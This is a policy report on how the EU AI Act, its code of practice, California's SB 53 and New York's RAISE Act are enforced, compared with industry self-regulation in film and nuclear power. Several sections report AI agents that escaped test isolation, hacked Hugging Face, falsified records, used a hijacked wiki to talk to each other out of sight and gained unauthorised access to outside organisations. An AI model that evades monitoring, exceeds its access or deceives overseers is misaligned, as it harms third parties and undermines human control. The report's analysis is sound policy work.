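The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text was more than two months late, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks that signers had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final text requires signers to consider discrimination, along with threats to democracy, privacy and the environment, when they look for risks beyond the four mandatory ones. Each company then decides which of these additional risks its model poses.

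The copyright chapter also became weaker. The third draft committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third parties had respected copyright owners' opt-outs when collecting web data. The final text omits this commitment, although many developers rely on data that others have collected, as they did with LAION-5B.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported that large AI developers had privileged access to the drafting, including special workshops with the experts in charge. Both changes suited those developers, but this doesn't show that lobbying caused them. There was a legal argument for at least the first change, because the act defines systemic risk by the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The experts said only that they had faced difficult trade-offs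 and challenging legal constraints.

Lobbying continued after the drafts. In early July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI are not on the list.

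Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said the copyright rules were excessive and much else in the code and the act would harm innovation. Google signed, but warned that slow approvals, departures from existing copyright law or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

Kaplan was right that the code is more detailed than the act. For example, the act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. His point about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta must still comply with the act but has given up the method of complying that the Commission has already accepted. Meta's refusal may have had more to do with staying free to argue about what the law requires. It later signed the EU's separate code on marking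 AI-generated content, so it doesn't oppose such codes in general.

xAI's partial signature is more valuable than it might seem, because the safety chapter is the part most relevant to dangerous releases. The chapter even mentions non-consensual intimate images among the risks that signers should consider. Yet when Grok produced such images in January 2026, the Commission used the Digital Services Act against X, since it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

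Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but few of the companies with the loosest practices did. Unlike a pledge, the code is backed by a law that also applies to non-signers who offer their models in the EU. Whether non-signers meet the same standard depends on enforcement.

### The powers that began in August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office could ask companies for information but could not compel them to provide it. It held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still regards these as its first choice. If talking fails, the Commission can now take four kinds of action:

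1. Demand documents and other information.
2. Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. Order a company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. Fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so a company cannot benefit from having its European headquarters in a country with a slow regulator. If a company offers binding commitments to fix a problem, the Commission can accept them and close the matter.

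According to the law firm WSGR, models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until August 2027. Withdrawing an open-weight model would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

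The Commission's questions varied by company. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The Commission contacted those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A year after the duty began, many developers had published only a brief summary or none. The law had evidently not changed their practice while nobody could enforce it.

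Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers would stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores the first request will get a second, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

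Outsiders had been asking these questions for years but had no power to require answers. The AI Office now has that power, although the public may not see the answers.

### A small office with a large task

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one person for each company that received a request in August. The experts behind the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

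Officials may need to repeat some of the tests in a company's report to find out whether it is accurate, because companies choose which tests to describe and how to interpret them. One case can also produce more material than people can read, as it did for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

The number of staff at the AI Office affects whether the fines deter anyone. Suppose a company would gain 1 percent of its annual turnover by skipping a test, and would pay the maximum fine of 3 percent if the office found out. Skipping the test would be profitable unless the chance of being fined was more than one in three. The company might also fear an order to withdraw the model, which could cost it much more than the fine.

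The AI Office has tried to make violations easier to find. Mätzler reports that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. An employee with evidence of a false report could save the office months of work.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office faced its first difficult cases in 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that he also mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had not publicly raised over particular incidents before.

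Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

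The companies' best defence may be that the act doesn't cover the incident. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that the attack came from an unreleased model during an internal test, so the act's security and incident-reporting duties did not clearly apply.

Two points may count against the companies' interpretation. About 5 percent of OpenAI's agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model publicly available that month, so the incident did not involve only unreleased models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this view, because signers promise to manage risks throughout a model's development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the act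 to activities it excludes. If the companies are right, the EU has strict rules for releasing a dangerous model but much weaker rules for building one.

By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Three civil society groups had asked for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary, in an open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results rather than rely on them.

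### Whether the code changed a release

It is hard to find a model that a company delayed, tested differently or kept out of Europe because of the code. OpenAI cited its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta kept some models that handle images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but it announced that decision in 2024, a year before the code was published.

The evidence of an effect on safety frameworks is better. In August 2025, when the act's duties began, xAI completed its framework and published its overdue report on Grok 4. The timing suggests that the EU rules contributed, but xAI was also late in keeping its Seoul promise and had faced public criticism over Grok 4. The act didn't yet require a report on Grok 4, which had gone on sale in July. The longer frameworks of 2026 also came as American deadlines approached, so the code's contribution is difficult to isolate.

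The clearest change is in reporting to a regulator. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission after its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The 2023 and 2024 pledges gave no authority the power to demand such a report. The agents used the wiki in the spring, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly. He said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what a company planned to do.

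The code's confidentiality may hide other effects. The Commission says its dialogues with companies are meant to improve how they assess and reduce risks. If an official persuaded a company to add a test before a launch, neither would have to disclose it, and the Commission's account of the dialogues gives no examples.

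## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Many of them had already promised to do this at the Seoul summit, but there was no penalty for failing. The state can fine a company that breaks the law, but unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 doesn't let officials test a model or order a recall.

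### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a much stricter law, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed comprehensive safety protocols before training began. A new state board would have issued guidance, updated the law's scope and set standards for audits. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

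Eight California members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put those recommendations into law. The committee called it "very light-touch" because it relied on disclosure and set no particular safety standards.

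Anthropic supported SB 53, while several business groups opposed it or demanded changes. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet the objections.

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million |
| Strictest duties for developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue | The same duties only above $500 million |
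| Companies report some kinds of incident even if they cause no harm | Companies report those kinds only if they cause harm |
| The attorney general can change which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature |
| Companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally | Companies send the state confidential summaries |
| Protection for contractors who blow the whistle | Protection for employees only |

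The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The change to incident reporting mattered within a year.

### Duties and thresholds

*SB 53*, as published by GovBuddy, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

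| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as its intended uses | Also a summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Tell the state about risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
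| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine for breaking the publishing and reporting rules | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

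Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

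The rule on new models addresses the missing system cards of 2025. A company has to publish its report by the time it makes the model available, so a card that arrives three or six weeks later breaks the law if the model is above the threshold. OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. That claim would now depend on a count of operations rather than on OpenAI's opinion. The rule doesn't apply when a company shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it, so a company might try to avoid the rule by describing a large public preview that way.

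SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. SB 53 itself does not protect disclosures to journalists.

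### Who writes the rules

SB 53 lists ten topics for a safety framework, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. It doesn't set a minimum for any of them. In the committee's words, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for four weeks, then launches one after two weeks. The attorney general can now sue, whereas under the Seoul commitments the company would only have been embarrassed. A second company that promises to test "as appropriate" and launches after two days has probably not broken its promise. The more specific promise carries more legal risk, which gives the first company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers and dates from the next version of its promise.

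SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could lawfully have replaced it as it did in February 2026. OpenAI could likewise weaken its safeguards after a rival's careless release without violating its framework, because the clause allowing this would be part of the framework.

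The law still improves on a pledge because large developers can't opt out or quietly ignore the frameworks they publish. But legislators wrote in the bill that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that SB 53 had made anyone more careful.

The low maximum fine is another weakness. The smallest company that could face it has $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be around 15 times as high.

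### The attack that did not count as an incident

Legislators held a hearing on 10 August 2026 about the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them clearly did not apply.

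| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the July attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported deaths or injuries |
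| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to those involving actual harm. As a result, the words "causing death or bodily injury" excluded the most obvious description of what had happened. An earlier version of the bill might have required a report.

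The fourth part does not require harm, so it provided the best argument for reporting. OpenAI's agents had evaded their isolation, and some had falsified records. The exception for tests shouldn't decide whether OpenAI had to report this, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the falsification was small in scale, and the state could reasonably doubt that this behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That standard is vague enough that officials could also have concluded the opposite.

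The public might not have learned anything from a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the bill could be triggered in several ways. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The vetoed bill counted a model's autonomous behaviour as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, when no user had requested it and it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to decide that the attack increased that risk, and the model would have had to meet SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost.

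It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could already stop its agents in June, but its staff let the test continue after an alert, so a legal duty to have an off switch might have changed nothing. Audits are more likely to have helped, because an outside auditor might have noticed months before July that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on these tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits.

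On 21 August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls.

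The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but its definition of an incident would exclude the agents' later break-in at one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which involved no third party. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the request. It had already adopted costly monitoring after the attack, and a law would impose similar costs on its American rivals, as in the two-company example.

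### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made a more detailed complaint.

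In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it will place the model in one of three tiers, which determine the precautions. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

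OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking, "critical". OpenAI called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated.

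The Midas Project has a strong argument if the three models are above the compute threshold. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and to summarise, in each model's report, the assessments made under that framework and their results. OpenAI seems to have broken the first rule if it never assigned the tiers, and the second if it assigned them but left them out of the system cards. Its best reply may be that its other assessments are equivalent, but that is hard to argue for loss of control.

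The complaint also shows how a company can use one document to satisfy the law and another to guide its decisions, leaving outsiders to work out which one it must follow. OpenAI's maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier. The Midas Project can't bring that case, because only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

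### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI, but apparently on other grounds. He had opened a formal investigation into the attack by early September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

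The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a provision of the civil code covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. The title page does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a practice can be "unlawful" if it violates another statute. SB 53 also states that its duties add to those in other laws, so OpenAI can't argue that complying with it rules out this kind of case.

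The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, and describes its answer to the subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

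Some of the complaint's allegations resemble violations of SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, including a promise of continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The older laws have practical advantages for the state. It doesn't have to prove how many operations OpenAI used to train a model, or that anyone faced a catastrophic risk. It can also ask the court for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI runs its tests, and for an order making OpenAI give up profits.

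The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack, each defendant would owe $44 million, far more than the same attack would probably cost under SB 53.

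The suit is a state version of the case that lawyers in 2023 thought the Federal Trade Commission could bring. Bonta may also be able to rely on a contract. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model.

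Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their systems from causing harm. They are seeking a court order instead of fines. Their case would have a judge decide a question about the whole industry that legislators mostly avoided.

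### Capable models below the compute threshold

SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better methods had contributed more than computing power to recent progress.

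If Kaplan counted operations the same way the law does, SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a safety report with most of its 2026 models, or to report incidents involving them, even catastrophic ones. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so the gap may have made little difference to its practice. But it does so voluntarily, and the law sets no minimum standard for those models.

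The problem is likely to grow. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. A model that needs 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would be well above the threshold. A rival could match it in 2027 with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, so SB 53 would not require the rival to publish anything about its model. The second model would be just as dangerous, and more companies could afford to train it.

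The whistleblower rules are broader because they also cover dangers from models trained with less compute. But they apply only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold, so no part of the law covers an efficient developer that has always stayed below it.

The advantage of compute as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. But outsiders usually have to guess at compute, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. A watchdog could therefore accuse a company of breaking the law over a model the law doesn't cover, and the company could disprove the accusation only by disclosing a figure it prefers to keep secret.

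Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover more models but could include many that are no longer near the frontier. A test of measured abilities would track the danger more closely, but it would give companies a reason to make their models look less capable on it. The law could also keep the compute threshold and add any model that a covered company describes as its most capable. That would close much of the gap for large developers, but not for a new company that trains capable models with less compute.

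California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. It must consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt any of the changes.

### New York's RAISE Act and the case for federal rules

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores helped write. That version would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that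 brought it much closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Oversight | Existing emergency office receives reports | New office within the Department of Financial Services |

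New York's most useful addition may be the new office, since California sends reports to an agency that mainly handles disasters. The shorter deadline also helps, but only for incidents that companies must report. In both states, the governor's objections turned a bill restricting dangerous models into one that mainly required disclosure.

Opponents of state laws argue that AI is a national matter. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that he did not regret opposing it and that regulation would work better at the federal level. If dozens of states wrote their own definitions and deadlines, companies would spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on testing, and small developers would struggle most. One large state could also set policy for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators. No state can negotiate with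 China, either. Forlini reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called in September for federal regulation and for government help in arranging an international slowdown.

The objection about conflicting rules is weak so far. A company that reports within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline as well, and the two states require similar documents. The objection would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited. The argument about foreign developers is better, because a state attorney general has little power over a company in Beijing that publishes its weights online. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so without state laws American developers would again be relying on voluntary pledges.

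SB 53 allows California to let companies report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company that does so and fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, even if the federal law is weaker.

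## Self-policing in film, nuclear power and chemicals

American AI developers still set many of their own safety rules. Film studios, nuclear utilities and chemical companies have done the same, largely to win back public trust or avoid government regulation. The studios enforced their rules for about twenty years, and nuclear plants became much more reliable. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme seem to have had fewer accidents, but they did not cut pollution faster than companies that stayed out.

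### The film code of 1930

In 1922, after film-star scandals and public anger over salacious films, the largest American film companies formed a trade association and hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General, to run it. A US government study, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), concluded that the association wanted to prevent censorship laws rather than to improve films for moral reasons. The companies cleaned up their films at first, then gradually disregarded their pledges.

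Seven states and many cities had censors who could cut or ban a film, and the studios made more than 60 percent of their domestic sales in those places, according to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. The arrival of sound made the censors' cuts more damaging, because removing a scene put the dialogue out of step with the picture. Producers therefore wanted to know before filming what they could show.

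The association published the Production Code in March 1930. The Code listed forbidden material and declared that no film should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". But studios did not have to submit scripts for review. If the association's reviewers objected to a finished film, a jury of production heads from the member studios made the final decision. The jurors had reason to be lenient, since any of them might need a favourable ruling on their own next film.

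Competition soon strained the Code. The major studios' big-city theatres brought in about 70 percent of revenue, and as the Depression reduced audiences, daring films were a quick way to fill seats there. In 1932 the chief reviewer, Jason Joy, read the script of MGM's *Red-Headed Woman*, a comedy about a woman who rises in society through a series of affairs and goes unpunished. He feared that other studios would start "trying to figure out ways of topping this particular picture". Paramount's new head of production dropped the studio's conservative policy to be "as daring as possible". The jury did little to stop this ratchet.

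Maltby nevertheless considers the story that studios ignored the Code until 1934 largely a legend. The association made script review compulsory in September 1931 and banned new gangster films. Several studios then turned to sexual themes instead. By then the Code had reduced the number of censors' cuts by 30 to 50 percent. In 1933 the reviewers stopped recommending changes and began calling scenes inadmissible. The studios later exaggerated how bad their earlier films had been, because a dramatic repentance made federal regulation look unnecessary.

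### Boycotts, certificates and theatres

Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on Hays's staff, thought the studios would obey only under outside pressure. He secretly helped Catholic leaders plan a campaign, and in April 1934 a committee of bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The only large boycott was in Philadelphia, which the organisers chose because Warner Bros., the last studio still resisting Breen, owned many theatres there. Receipts reportedly fell by 40 percent.

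Maltby argues that bad publicity frightened the studios more than lost ticket sales did. Nearly forty religious and educational organisations had already called for federal regulation. The libertarian magazine Reason describes federal censorship at the time as a "distinct and looming possibility", and says the Catholic campaigners encouraged the studios' fear of it.

In June the association's board gave in. It put Breen in charge of a stronger review office, the Production Code Administration, and abolished the jury, so a studio could appeal only to the presidents of the member companies. Every approved film would carry a certificate, and the members agreed not to release a film without one. The rule also covered industry-owned theatre chains, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Production Code Administration (Hays Office)*. A producer who defied Breen would therefore lose access to the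 theatres where films made most of their money.

The bishops also insisted on a $25,000 fine for violations. Maltby calls it "window dressing", because the association never collected it and would probably have broken antitrust law by trying. The certificate worked better than a fine because it removed the profit from breaking the rules, and nobody had to catch the offender or go to court.

Practice changed within weeks. Breen rejected Mae West's *It Ain't No Sin* on 2 June, and Paramount heavily re-edited it within four days. After New York's censors also objected, the film received its certificate in August as *Belle of the Nineties*. Breen told Hays that month that he had never seen such a high proportion of acceptable scripts.

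The change had other causes besides the certificate. Breen had won over most of the studios by March, before the bishops announced the Legion. RKO's *Little Women*, released in November 1933, had also shown that a wholesome literary film could be one of the year's biggest successes, and studios find it easier to give up daring films when they have something else that sells.

### How the Code lost its hold

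The studios' control of theatres was also an antitrust problem. Independent theatre owners complained for years about the studios' terms for supplying films, and in 1938 the Justice Department sued the studios. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* in 1948, and over the following years the largest studios had to give up their theatres. The new owners could decide for themselves whether to show a film without a certificate.

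In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without Breen's approval, and it made money. The threat of government censorship was also fading, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1952 that the First Amendment protected films. Meanwhile, television was taking the studios' audience. *Hollywood's Censor* (Doherty, 2007) describes the Academy Awards of March 1954, which about 43 million people watched at home while theatres stood half empty. Breen, who was retiring, received an honorary award, and best picture went to *From Here to Eternity*, whose posters showed a couple in bathing suits embracing in the surf.

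The Code remained formally in force until 1968, when the industry replaced it with ratings, which tell audiences what to expect from a film instead of forbidding the studio to make it. The Code had lasted through two decades of competition among the studios, and it weakened once a company could defy it and still find theatres. The court ruling, television and changing tastes all arrived within a few years of each other, so it's hard to say how much of the decline each caused.

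### When a restored floor is censorship

Many people would not regard the stricter enforcement of 1934 as an improvement. The Code banned stories about relationships between black and white people. Breen once suggested that RKO replace the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in a script, to make the film sound less like radical propaganda. A Protestant critic complained in 1935 that the Code dealt too much with sex and too little with films about entrenched privilege and economic injustice. Breen's private letters were virulently antisemitic.

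Enforcement changed how films referred to forbidden subjects more than it removed those subjects. Writers learned to hint at an affair so that experienced viewers would understand but children would not, and the studio could deny that it had meant to suggest one. In 1935 the reviewers removed a shot of rain falling on a door because they thought it signified prostitution.

A gatekeeper for AI models would bring the same risk of censorship. The risk is smaller if the gatekeeper's rules cover specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, and if companies can appeal to someone outside the industry. Breen's rules were broad, and only the heads of the studios could overrule him.

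### The nuclear institute

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities unconnected to the plant suffered too. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites a study that found that the market value of electrical utilities as a group fell. Later that year, the American utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect one another. Its first chairman called each licensed company "a hostage of each other licensee" and said that an accident at any plant would affect them all.

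The standard account of the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from that remark. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews. He describes safety before the accident as appalling and credits the institute with much of the improvement that followed.

The institute's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public, partly so that plant staff will speak openly about problems. But it shares them with the heads of the utilities at a private meeting, where the chief executive of a badly run plant has to face rivals whose businesses could be ruined by an accident there. Poor grades can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the grades when setting them. The insurer also requires its members to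 belong to the institute.

If a utility put up with the embarrassment and the higher premiums, the institute could turn as a last resort to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 the institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the agency ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They borrow Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The utilities were able to cooperate partly because government regulation limited competition between them.

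American plants did improve. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to US government statistics. James Ellis, then head of the institute, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that the typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 usually went a full year without doing so. Automatic shutdowns are a useful measure of safety because each one means something has gone wrong. Output is a weaker measure because a plant can run for months with a serious hidden fault.

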